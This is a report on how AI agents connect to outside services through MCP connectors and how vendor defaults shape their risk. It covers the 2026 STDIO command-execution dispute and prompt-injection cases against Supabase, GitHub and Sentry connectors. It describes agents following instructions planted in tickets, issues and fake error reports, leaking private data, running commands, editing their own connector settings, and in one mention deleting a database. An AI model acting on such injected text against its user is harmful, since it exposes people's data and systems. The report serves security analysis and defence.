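# Third-party tool connections and vendor defaults as sources of risk in AI agents

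## How an agent is connected to outside software and who sets its permissions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other software, such as looking up a customer, editing a file, sending a message or querying a database. The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text, so it cannot do any of these things on its own. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) notes that a model's output can contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them.

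That other process is ordinary software, and several companies are usually involved. The host application is the program the user works in, such as a chat app or a coding tool. It runs the model and passes the model's requests to connectors, which are software that lets an agent read from or act on another service. Connectors include plugins and MCP servers. MCP servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 so that any AI application could find and call outside tools in the same way. A skill is a package of instructions and resources that an agent loads on demand. It acts as a connector only when it includes code that reaches another service.

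Each part comes with default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. An agent can do harm only through its connections, so these defaults limit the damage it can do. A mistaken output from the model can delete records if the connector allows deletion by default, but it produces only a wrong answer on a screen if the connector is read-only.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a worker at a small software company asks a chat app to summarise support ticket 4182. The company keeps its tickets with an outside helpdesk service, and an administrator has installed a connector for it. The sequence in this example follows *Architecture overview*, the Model Context Protocol standard's own technical introduction.

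Before the worker types anything, the host requests a list of tools from every installed connector. A tool is one action that the connector offers. The helpdesk connector returns three tools, which read a ticket, reply to a ticket and close a ticket. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that specifies which inputs it accepts (here, a ticket number). The host merges the lists and places the result in the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. Hosts with many connectors may instead load the descriptions a few at a time.

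The worker's request joins that context. Instead of an answer, the model now produces a tool call containing the name of the reading tool and the number 4182 in a fixed format. Nobody told it to use that tool. The standard's current rules, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describe tools as "model-controlled", which means the model can select them based on the context and the user's prompt.

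The host intercepts the call and applies its approval rules, which may let the call run at once or hold it until the worker clicks to allow it. The host then sends the call to the helpdesk connector, which presents a credential to the helpdesk service. The service checks the credential and releases the ticket, and the connector returns the ticket to the host, normally as text. The host adds that text to the context. The model then generates either the summary or another tool call, which restarts the cycle.

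The agent's context now contains the worker's request, the three tool descriptions and a ticket written by a customer, who could be anyone with an email address. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the text's instructions instead of the user's. If the model treats a sentence in the ticket as an instruction, it can use the tools for replying and closing, although the worker asked only for a summary. Tool descriptions can also create vulnerabilities. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers, traces several classes of flaw to models reading those descriptions as trusted context before composing a call.

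### Local servers, remote servers and their credentials

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer or on a network. A local server is a package that the host starts as a child process, and connectors that give an agent access to the user's files often work this way. Padilla writes that a local server runs under the user's identity, inherits the user's files and environment, and cannot be reached by other machines. A remote server usually serves many hosts. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, runs one on its own platform. Anyone on the internet can call a remote server unless its operator adds access controls.

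A service needs proof that a caller is allowed to act. This proof is usually an access token, a string that the caller presents instead of a password. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and data it allows. A helpdesk token might allow only reading tickets, or it might allow everything an administrator can do. Services usually check only the string, so anyone who copies a token can do everything it allows.

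OAuth is the standard for granting an application limited access to a user's account without giving it the password. When the host first calls a protected remote connector, the connector rejects the call and directs the host to an authorisation server. The host opens that server's login page, the worker signs in and approves the request, and the server issues a token that the host attaches to every later call. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, which its maintainers have revised several times, build on OAuth but leave login optional. Local connectors instead read their credentials from environment settings on the user's machine.

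A host should request only the scopes it needs, and the connector can name them when it refuses the first call. If the connector names none, the host by default requests every scope on the connector's published list. Under the standard, that list is meant to be minimal, with further scopes requested when a task calls for them. But the people who build and run the connector decide what goes on the list, so a careless one produces a broad token that nobody deliberately chose.

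The connector may log in to the service behind it with a different credential from the token the host uses to access the connector. The MCP specification does not cover how the connector logs in to that service (Stack Overflow, 2026). It can use a password, an API key or an OAuth token. An API key is an access token that a user typically creates in a service's settings and pastes into another program, and it often works until someone revokes it. Agents still use such keys. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, the analytics company's live count for its own connector, puts OAuth at 83.9% of agent sign-ins and personal API keys at 16.1%.

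### Four places to set a permission

The company in the example wants an agent that reads tickets but never closes them. It can enforce that in the token, in the connector's own options, in the host's approval rules or in the helpdesk service.

The simplest solution is a read-only token. The service will refuse a call to close a ticket made with such a token, regardless of what the model produced or the connector passed on. But the service provider decides which scopes exist, and if the helpdesk issues only tokens with full access, nobody further along can request narrower access. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reports in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete.

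A connector's author may offer a read-only mode or switches for individual tools, and decides which settings apply on installation. A connector may also match its tool list to the token, so that an agent with read-only scope never receives the closing tool. It can also pause during a call to prompt the user for input, which the July 2026 version of the standard made easier for remote servers. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, a manager at Supabase, a database host, welcomed the change as a way to confirm with the user before a query deletes data.

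The host's approval rules determine which calls run immediately and which wait for the user's approval. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host enforces consent requirements and security policy for every connection. The protocol's rules for tools add that a human should always be able to deny a call, and that applications should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, so a host that never asks for approval can still conform. Asking once may not be enough either, because the NSA warns that an approved connector can often change its capabilities, or the data it reaches, without triggering a new prompt.

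The service behind the connector has its own permissions, which apply whether a person or an agent is calling. The helpdesk can block the token's account from closing tickets or require a second confirmation. It can also keep deleted tickets recoverable for a month, the only one of all these settings that still helps after damage is done.

A call succeeds only if all four places let it pass. If *T*, *C*, *H* and *S* stand for the sets of actions that the token, the connector, the host and the service permit, the agent can do through that connector whatever lies in all of them at once:

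*T* ∩ *C* ∩ *H* ∩ *S*

Any one of the four settings can block an action, so a loose default does harm only when the other three are also loose. But someone who steals the connector's token can call the service directly, bypassing the connector's options and the host's prompts, so that only *T* ∩ *S* still limits what they can do. A local server also poses a risk because its code runs with the user's rights on the machine. The host's prompts control what the model requests from that program, but not what the program does once it has started.

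### Why the connectors add up

Most companies would use more than one connector. If the ticket agent also has connectors for email and for the company's code, it can do everything that any of the three permits. The host gives the model all the tools in one list, and the model can select any of them in response to any text in the context. A sentence in a support ticket can therefore lead the agent to send an email, even though the helpdesk connector cannot send one.

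Combining connectors also creates risks that no single connector carries. An agent that can both read customer records and send email could leak those records. With only the first connector, it would have no way to send them out, and with only the second, it would have little confidential information to leak. MCP's designers separated connectors from one another, so a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. But the model works on the host's side, where the output of every connector arrives.

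The NSA describes a demonstration involving the messaging service WhatsApp. Researchers connected one host to a trusted WhatsApp connector and to a malicious connector of their own. They used the malicious connector's tool descriptions to manipulate the host into exposing WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting the user's approval. A review of the WhatsApp connector alone could have missed the danger, because that connector had only supplied messages, as intended.

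### Who sets which default

Even the simple ticket request involves seven parties. One is the operator of a registry, a public list that people use to find and install connectors.

| Party | Part in the ticket example | Default it normally sets |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model that picks the tool | How readily the model calls tools, and how it responds to instructions inside tool results |
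| Host maker | Builds the chat app | Which calls wait for approval, and how long an approval lasts |
| Connector author | Writes the helpdesk connector | Which tools are on at installation, and which scopes the connector asks for |
| Service provider | Runs the helpdesk | Which scopes exist, how long tokens last, whether users can undo a deletion |
| Registry operator | Runs the list where the administrator found the connector | What checks a connector passes before it appears |
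| Deploying organisation | Puts the agent to work with its own accounts and data | Which connectors staff may use, and which account the agent acts under |
| User | Types the request | Usually none, but approves logins and single calls |

A company can fill several of these roles at once. Anthropic develops models and makes host applications, and Sentry provides both a service and the connector to it. When different companies fill the roles, the one that chooses a default often cannot know what the setting will protect. The NSA gives the example of a connector that reports the weather. Its developer might deploy it without restrictions, which is reasonable for weather, and someone might later reuse it to process data about the people at a location. The deploying organisation is best placed to notice the problem because it knows its own data, but it can tighten only the settings that the other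 parties have made adjustable.

### From ChatGPT plugins to a shared standard

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. These plugins already had many features of today's tool connections. Each had a manifest, a short file with one description for humans and another for the model, and ChatGPT put documentation for the enabled plugins in the model's context. The sample manifest that OpenAI published set authentication to "none".

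OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. The company limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms. Third-party developers wrote most of the other plugins, and OpenAI did not guarantee their safety, as the business school MIT Sloan noted.

Plugins caught on slowly. In June 2023, the software developer Willison (2023) relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought plugins had not yet found product-market fit. Plugins also tied developers who wrote connectors to one vendor's format. In its launch post, OpenAI had predicted that open standards would emerge.

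The standard that prevailed, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) recount how David Soria Parra pitched an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024. The two built it over the following months, and Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. A version with remote servers and login rules followed in March 2025. OpenAI adopted MCP the same month, and by December 2025 Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it.

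On 9 December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP over to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it, with backing from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction. The maintainers control the text of the standard, but other companies set the defaults in their own products. According to MCP's own documentation, in a line the NSA quotes, the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

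MCP's maintainers measure its use by downloads of its software kits, which have grown nearly eightfold in a year. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against some 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated build systems can fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure of what agents do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that at one large host, ChatGPT, users' MCP tool calls had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026.

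## Starting programs on the user's computer: the 2026 dispute over MCP's local mode

A host application starts a local connector by running a program on the user's computer. In 2026, Anthropic and OX Security, which sells software-security products, disagreed over who must make sure that this program is a connector.

### How a host starts a local connector

The local mode is called STDIO, short for standard input/output, the text channels that programs on one machine commonly use to exchange data. The host writes requests to the connector's input and reads replies from its output. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places a local connector, unlike a remote one, inside the same trust boundary as its host.

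The host starts a local program using a settings entry, often in a file that the user can edit. The entry names the program, the arguments to pass to it and any environment settings, such as an API key. If the helpdesk connector from the earlier example ran locally, its entry might name Python as the program and the file containing the connector's code as an argument. On a laptop, the program runs with the user's permissions.

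MCP's official developer kits, libraries of ready-made code in ten programming languages, include the launching code, so developers do not have to write it. The kit runs whatever program the entry names, without first checking that it is a connector. If the program is something else, the kit returns an error, but CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reported that the error comes after the command has run. If an entry names a program for deleting files, the program therefore deletes them before the kit returns the error.

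This is harmless when the developer writes the entry. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* compares two versions of the same few lines of code. In one, the developer has typed in the program and its arguments, so every user starts the same connector. In the other, the product copies both from whatever a user submits. Even the second version may be harmless on a personal laptop, where the user could run the same program without the host. On a web service, however, the program starts on the company's server with the service's permissions, and the entry may come from a customer or a stranger.

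The host's approval rules for tool calls can't stop the program from starting, because it starts before it has offered any tools. Much therefore depends on the settings. Dive, a desktop host, had a flaw that allowed tampering with its connector configuration, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that an attacker who controls that configuration effectively controls every tool the application can call.

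### What OX Security found

The research began in November 2025. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers were examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, when they found that users could define their own local connector and that any command they entered ran on the server. The researchers first suspected a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to MCP's official developer kits.

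OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026, after more than 30 disclosure processes with vendors and maintainers. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten products with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. OX marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. Upsonic had added a warning for developers, and OX marked the other six products only as "reported".

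Most of these products let users define a local connector and then ran its command unchecked. According to the product entries in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, the products differed in who could do this. LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies reach many AI models, required a valid key. Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register for one. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, had an automatic login that let in anonymous visitors. Even when GPT Researcher ran on a user's own machine, a malicious web page the user opened could trigger a command.

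Letta and DocsGPT offer hosted services for building agents. Their settings pages let customers add only remote connectors, but the servers behind those pages still accepted local connectors if someone altered the request. OX Security ran commands on Letta's production servers this way. Both companies have since fixed the flaw on their own platforms.

In coding tools, the agent itself could write the entry. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, let that agent edit the file listing its connectors. When OX Security placed instructions on a web page, the agent followed them and added a connector, which Windsurf started without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot require at least one user action before such an edit. OX objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what the new entry will do.

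OX also submitted a harmless test connector to 11 registries. Nine accepted it without a security review, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. This finding concerns registries more than STDIO, since a person who installs a malicious local connector will run its code no matter how the host launches it.

### Confirmed cases and the figure of 200,000

OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, and several vendors confirmed individual flaws by fixing them. The evidence for the headline figure of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is much weaker. VentureBeat reports that OX's scan found about 7,000 servers with STDIO active on public internet addresses, and that OX extrapolated the larger number from them. A server with STDIO active is vulnerable only if the product also lets an outsider influence the settings entry, and a scan for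 STDIO does not establish this for each server.

OX's figure of more than 150 million downloads has a similar weakness, because it includes copies of the developer kits in products whose developers fixed the command. OX also wrote that the flaw let it take over thousands of public servers, but its technical write-up gives detailed case studies of only four products.

OX Security has a commercial interest in the problem appearing serious. Its disclosure ends with an announcement that its platform now detects unsafe STDIO settings, and its *New Webinar* presents the company's VibeSec product as built for this kind of gap. This interest is a reason for caution about totals that nobody has counted, though it gives little reason to doubt the flaws that vendors patched.

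Attackers have since used at least one flaw of this kind. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to its list of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. The flaw was in two functions for testing a connector before saving it. Both accepted a complete settings entry and started the program it named. According to MITRE's public record, *CVE-2026-42271*, the functions checked for a valid key but not for the user's role, so an employee's low-privilege key was enough to run commands on the server.

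### OX's case for a fix in the developer kits

OX argues that a safer default in the launching code could protect all of the thousands of products that rely on it, whereas each developer must now discover the danger separately. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers told ITPro. They consider it unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers to find and fix a weakness in an official kit that they trust.

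OX Security's best evidence is that similar flaws keep appearing in different products. Besides its own disclosures, it lists five related flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one in Cursor and one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. If the people closest to the protocol could make this mistake, better instructions to outside developers are unlikely to prevent it. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure that recurs across so many independent products is no longer a developer mistake.

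OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a developer who promotes a security product of his own, sets out:

- The kits would start only connectors described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what to run, and would no longer accept arbitrary commands.
- An allowlist, meaning a list of permitted programs, would block high-risk ones such as command shells by default.
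- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a kit would run a command with arguments supplied at run time.
- Registries would require security manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

Anthropic declined all four. Contrary to OX's description, a change to the kits would also not spread protection instantly, because each product would first have to adopt the new version. Products with user-defined connectors might also switch on the dangerous mode.

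### Anthropic's case for leaving the check to developers

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and, according to flyingpenguin, told OX that "this design does represent a secure default". Its replies are public only because OX released them, and it did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

The argument begins with the local mode's purpose, which is to start programs on the machine where someone has configured it. No general standard can specify in advance which programs users will want. In Anthropic's model, whoever controls the settings file is entitled to run commands on that machine, and gains no new power when the host runs one for them. In VentureBeat's account of this position, a restriction in the protocol would either break the local mode or move the attack into the launched program. Fixed limits on which programs may start would also make the standard unsuitable for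 some products.

STDIO is also safer than having a local connector listen on a network port, which may be open to other programs on the computer and sometimes to web pages. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local connectors because it limits access to the host. It describes STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable" and attributes the danger to intermediary services that start connectors on request, through which an attacker who takes over a web page can run commands on the machine.

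In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite reached a similar view after checking a connector he helps maintain. He pointed out that the products OX named were all hosts or other software that starts connectors. His connector never starts another one, so it has no setting for an attacker to change. He thought "the core of MCP" was too broad a description of the flaw, but he called the failure realistic and high-impact.

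Other software makers gave comparable answers. LangChain told OX that application authors must validate input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, a popular library for building connectors, replied that STDIO starts a program by design, as the specification requires. Cursor pointed out that its users must accept a change to the settings file. Google, by contrast, acknowledged a known issue in Gemini CLI but planned no near-term fix, according to flyingpenguin. Some vendors told OX that the commands ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. OX accepted that a sandbox could protect other customers' data, but noted that intruders could still use its computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

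Anthropic's premise about the settings file holds on a personal laptop whose owner edits the file, but not on a shared service such as Bisheng, where a newly registered customer has no right to run programs on the operator's server. In another reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for a coding tool that asks before editing its settings, but it does not cover Letta or Bisheng, where the server's owner never saw a request for permission.

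The developer kit cannot distinguish these situations, because it receives the same kind of text whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. The product therefore has to check who may submit an entry. But the kit could make developers confirm that they intend to run commands from outside, and Anthropic gives no reason against that specific proposal in its published replies.

### Whether an allowlist would have stopped the attacks

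When OX Security tested the products, two of them already had allowlists restricting which programs an entry could name. These were Flowise, a tool for building agents through a visual interface, and Upsonic, an agent framework. OX got past both allowlists because they included npx, a program that runs JavaScript packages. npx accepts an option that makes it run other commands, and neither product adequately controlled what it would do.

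LiteLLM's patch contains the same kind of list, according to *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), a post by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. The list permits seven programs, including npx, Python and Docker, and LiteLLM checks the program's name both when someone submits an entry and when the connector starts. All seven are general-purpose tools for running other code. The post mentions no check on their arguments, so the list alone may not stop the method OX used against Flowise.

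The patch's other main change, which probably matters more, lets only administrators use the functions for testing a connector. Those functions had been the easiest way to run a command without saving anything. Dholakia and Jaffer also stress that outsiders without a key could never reach the flaw. But the later attacks on the testing functions show that requiring a key was not enough protection when ordinary employees could hold one.

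OX proposed that the developer kits block command shells and other high-risk programs by default, according to CSO Online. That would have stopped the simplest attacks on products with no filter. But many legitimate connectors start through npx or Python, so blocking those programs would break connectors that people already use.

OX Security also suggested a stricter version, which would work better against outsiders. Developers would write out the complete commands in advance and let users choose among them, so an outsider could select a connector but not define a new one. A hosted service with a few approved connectors would lose little, but a coding tool would lose much of its usefulness because its users expect to add connectors that the tool's maker has never heard of.

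| Case | What gave an outsider control | Effect of a list of permitted program names | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise, Upsonic | Unrestricted arguments to a permitted program | Already in place, and OX got past it | Fix the complete command |
| LiteLLM | Any valid key could test a connector | Blocks simple attacks | Restrict the function to administrators |
| Letta, DocsGPT | The server accepted local connectors that its settings page did not offer | Blocks simple attacks | Switch off the local mode on the server |
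| Windsurf | The agent could edit its own connector settings | Blocks simple attacks | Show the user the full command and wait for approval |
| Registries | Users could install a malicious connector | Little, because it can start through a permitted program | Review connectors before listing them |

The proposed "dangerous mode" would not filter anything, but it might have helped Letta and DocsGPT. Their developers had left the local mode working on the server although customers were not supposed to use it. A required setting with an alarming name would have given the developers a reason to ask whether the code belonged there. Reviewers could also have searched for that name.

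### Changes to MCP's documentation

After OX's report, Anthropic updated SECURITY.md, the security file in MCP's code repository, to advise developers to use STDIO adapters "with caution". These adapters are the code that connects products to local connectors. VentureBeat dates the change to nine days after OX's first contact, which flyingpenguin dates to 7 January 2026. The new advice therefore appeared on about 16 January, three months before OX published. The researchers said the change "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. VentureBeat found no change to the protocol's behaviour by 1 May.

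Model Context Protocol's current *Security Policy* is more explicit about what the local mode does not protect against. It refers to a list of intentional behaviours that the maintainers do not treat as vulnerabilities, and summarises one common case. A malicious local connector can already run code because the host has started it, and a malicious host already controls the connector it started, so the developer kits do not defend either one against the other. The policy adds that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" (the SDK is the developer kit), and that organisations running local connectors with reduced permissions must enforce the isolation themselves.

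That summary concerns attacks between a host and its connector, but in most of OX's cases the attacker was a third party who had gained influence over the settings entry. The Model Context Protocol's guidance partly addresses this problem for hosts that offer one-click installation of local connectors. It requires them to show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user's explicit approval, but only recommends sandboxing the connector.

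These rules help a person installing a connector on a laptop. A hosted service that accepts entries from its customers needs different protection, because the customer who would approve the command may also be the attacker. The project's Security Interest Group, a forum for discussing threats to MCP, has taken up some of this work. Its topics, according to Model Context Protocol, include how hosts can verify the programs they start and how to isolate local connectors from the rest of the machine.

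## Supabase, GitHub and Sentry: official connectors that let in text from strangers

The attacks that OX Security demonstrated required some control over which program a host would start. The official connectors from Supabase, GitHub and Sentry gave outsiders an easier way to attack. A stranger could write a support ticket, a bug report or a fake error message, and the connector, working as designed, would deliver it to a developer's agent. The evidence for all three attacks comes from security researchers' tests rather than from known thefts.

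### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The ticket agent from the earlier example has all three capabilities once it can also read customer records and send email. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then cannot reach the model, or the model has no confidential data to reveal, or the model cannot send the data out.

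It is hard to guarantee that an agent cannot send data out. An email tool is an obvious way to do it, but a tool that requests a web page or loads an image can also send data to an attacker as part of the URL, and so can a link that the user clicks. Vendors have usually responded to attacks on their own products by blocking the route the data took. They cannot do that for people who combine connectors from different makers, which Willison says MCP encourages. GitHub's connector offered all three capabilities by itself.

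The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent can destroy data even if it has no way to send it out. For example, one deleted PocketOS's database on the hosting service Railway.

### Supabase: a support ticket that could read the database

Supabase released its connector in April 2025 so that developers could have coding agents query and change their databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes an attack by the security company General Analysis on a hypothetical business that keeps its customers' support tickets in the same database as its confidential records.

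A developer at this business asks the agent in Cursor, the code editor, to list the latest tickets. An attacker opened one of them as a customer and included instructions for the agent. The agent follows the instructions, reads a private table of credentials for other services, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

The business had protected its tables with row-level security, database rules that decide which rows each user may see. But the agent used a database role called service_role, which is exempt from those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, but accepts that the connector had higher privileges in this case. The rules were still running but did not restrict the agent.

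The connector also allowed writes by default. Supabase offered an optional read-only mode, and on 25 April 2025 it added an option to limit the connector to one project. By July, the sample configuration in the documentation switched both on. A developer who copied the sample would have been safe from this attack, because the agent could not have written the stolen data into the ticket.

Supabase had also started wrapping the connector's query results in a warning that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them, according to a company engineer posting as gregnr. The attack then stopped working in Supabase's tests, even against Claude Haiku 3.5, a less capable model. The engineer still called the warning a mitigation and said prompt injection was an unsolved problem. By September 2025, Supabase was discussing the wrapping under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", because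 it had reduced the risk without removing it.

Supabase's main advice became never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. The company admits that many of its users will find this hard. It had first responded to the attack by questioning General Analysis's set-up, but then accepted that "vibe coders", who build software largely by prompting an AI, often work directly on their live database. These users also have no security team to stop them. A warning in the documentation gives them little protection because they may never read it. A safer default would help them more.

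Supabase later extended read-only mode, which had originally covered only database queries. From version 0.5.5, it disabled every tool that makes changes, such as those that pause a project or deploy code. In October 2025, Supabase began hosting the connector itself (Supabase, 2025). Users now logged in through a browser instead of pasting in an access token, which was easy to publish by accident along with their code.

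But the default access stayed broad. In July 2026, Supabase's introduction to the connector recommended read-only mode and a single project "by default", yet its sample settings entry used the plain web address, which turns on neither restriction. An agent connected through that address can write to every project in the user's organisation. Addresses copied from Supabase's dashboard have the options filled in, so a user's protection depends on which page they copied from.

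In July 2025, a Supabase engineer said the company was working on tokens that would let users choose read or write access for each service. In May 2026, its documentation still told developers who registered their own OAuth application to grant write access to all available scopes. Read-only mode does not limit what someone who steals such a token can do with it.

### GitHub: from a public issue to private repositories

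GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an issue could expose the owner's private repositories.

The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. They planted instructions for an agent in an issue on the game's repository. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the game's open issues. The agent found the issue, read the private repositories and put information from them into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

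The agent could reach both public and private repositories because the connector worked through the owner's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. GitHub's older "classic" tokens divide access mainly by type of action, and their repository scope covers every repository the user can reach. The user in the demonstration mentioned only the game, but that did not narrow the token's access.

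GitHub already offered newer "fine-grained" tokens, which can cover a single repository, as the forum user losvedir pointed out in *GitHub MCP exploited* after the demonstration. If the token had covered only the game's repository, the same issue would have exposed nothing private. Claude Desktop's default settings also required the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

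Invariant Labs found no flaw in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem. It considered narrow tokens too rigid for many tasks and proposed that the host limit an agent to one repository per session. A user could still work on any repository, but text in one could not make the agent access another. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules, though the case for this rule does not depend on the product.

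GitHub nevertheless added several protections to the connector. GitHub (2025) announced in August 2025 that the hosted version had begun checking tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as passwords and access tokens. It blocks any secrets it finds by default, although most users can override the block. This check would not have protected the salary or the plan to move, which are private but are not the kind of secrets GitHub looks for. GitHub acknowledged that other data could still leak.

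In December, the connector also began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and passages that a web page would not display (GitHub, 2025). A person who checks an issue before giving it to an agent is therefore more likely to see the same text the model receives. The filter does not remove visible instructions.

The other change, lockdown mode, is more relevant to Invariant's attack but is optional. In public repositories, it hides from the agent any text written by people without push access, the permission to change the code directly. This removes untrusted content from the trifecta, but it is a serious drawback for maintainers who want an agent to sort through public bug reports, most of which come from strangers.

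Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested this mode in August 2026 on a repository that the tester did not maintain. The connector returned a stranger's issue in full with lockdown off and blocked it with lockdown on. Lockdown also blocked an issue whose author probably had push access, apparently because the tester's token could not look up other people's permissions. The mode therefore suits people who maintain a repository better than those who only read it.

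Lockdown mode has also had a flaw that, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, could cause the connector to reuse the result of one user's permission check for another user. This might let a stranger's text through.

In January 2026, GitHub (2026) also made the connector hide tools that a classic token lacks the scope to use. This makes the tool list more accurate but doesn't reduce what the agent can do, since GitHub would have refused those calls anyway. The agent can still reach as many repositories as before.

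Version 1.4.0 of the connector, which GitHub (2026) released in June, still enabled its tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default. Users had to switch on read-only mode and lockdown mode themselves. The guide that comes with it advises them to grant minimal scopes and create separate tokens for different projects. An agent with a classic token and the default settings could therefore still read a stranger's issue, open a private repository and write to a public one.

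### Sentry: a public address for error reports

When a website uses Sentry, code on its pages sends reports of errors in visitors' browsers to an address called a DSN (data source name). The browser needs this address, so it appears in the page's source code, where anyone can read it. Sentry considers the DSN safe to publish because people who have it can submit errors but cannot read the project's data.

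This was reasonable when only developers read the reports. Someone could fill a company's Sentry account with false errors, but a developer would still have to decide to act on them. Sentry's connector gave the same reports to coding agents, many of which can run commands on the developer's computer.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) demonstrated an attack through the Sentry connector. An attacker submits an error containing a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report, treats the false advice as genuine and runs the command with the developer's permissions. This can expose cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

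Here the trifecta was split between two products. Sentry's connector brought in the untrusted content, while the coding tool could read private data on the developer's machine and send it out. An attacker could also do more than steal data, because a program started this way can do almost anything the developer can.

Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and reports that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors in controlled tests. The number of exposed organisations is a poor measure of how many an attacker could harm, because a published DSN only lets strangers submit errors. An organisation is in danger only if somebody there also lets an agent read those errors and run commands. The tests are stronger evidence because they show agents completing the attack.

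Forkast relays Tenet's account of Sentry's response. Tenet reported the problem on 3 June 2026, and Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter for one string from Tenet's tests, which stops exact copies of the test, but an attacker can use different words. According to a copy of Sentry's code, the connector's documentation had included a section on prompt injection since at least May, so the company knew of the general risk before Tenet's report.

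Sentry has a good reason to leave the DSN open to strangers, because any secret password required for reports would have to be in each visitor's browser, where anyone could copy it. The connector could still use labels to distinguish Sentry's own advice more clearly from text in reports, since Tenet's disguise relied on the two looking alike. Supabase's experience suggests that such labels would make the attack less likely to work but wouldn't rule it out.

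### How often agents follow a stranger's instructions

Results differed across the three cases. Invariant Labs succeeded against Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models, but published a demonstration without a success rate. Supabase reported that a much weaker model resisted General Analysis's attack once the warning was added. A year later, Tenet succeeded in 85% of its controlled tests with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

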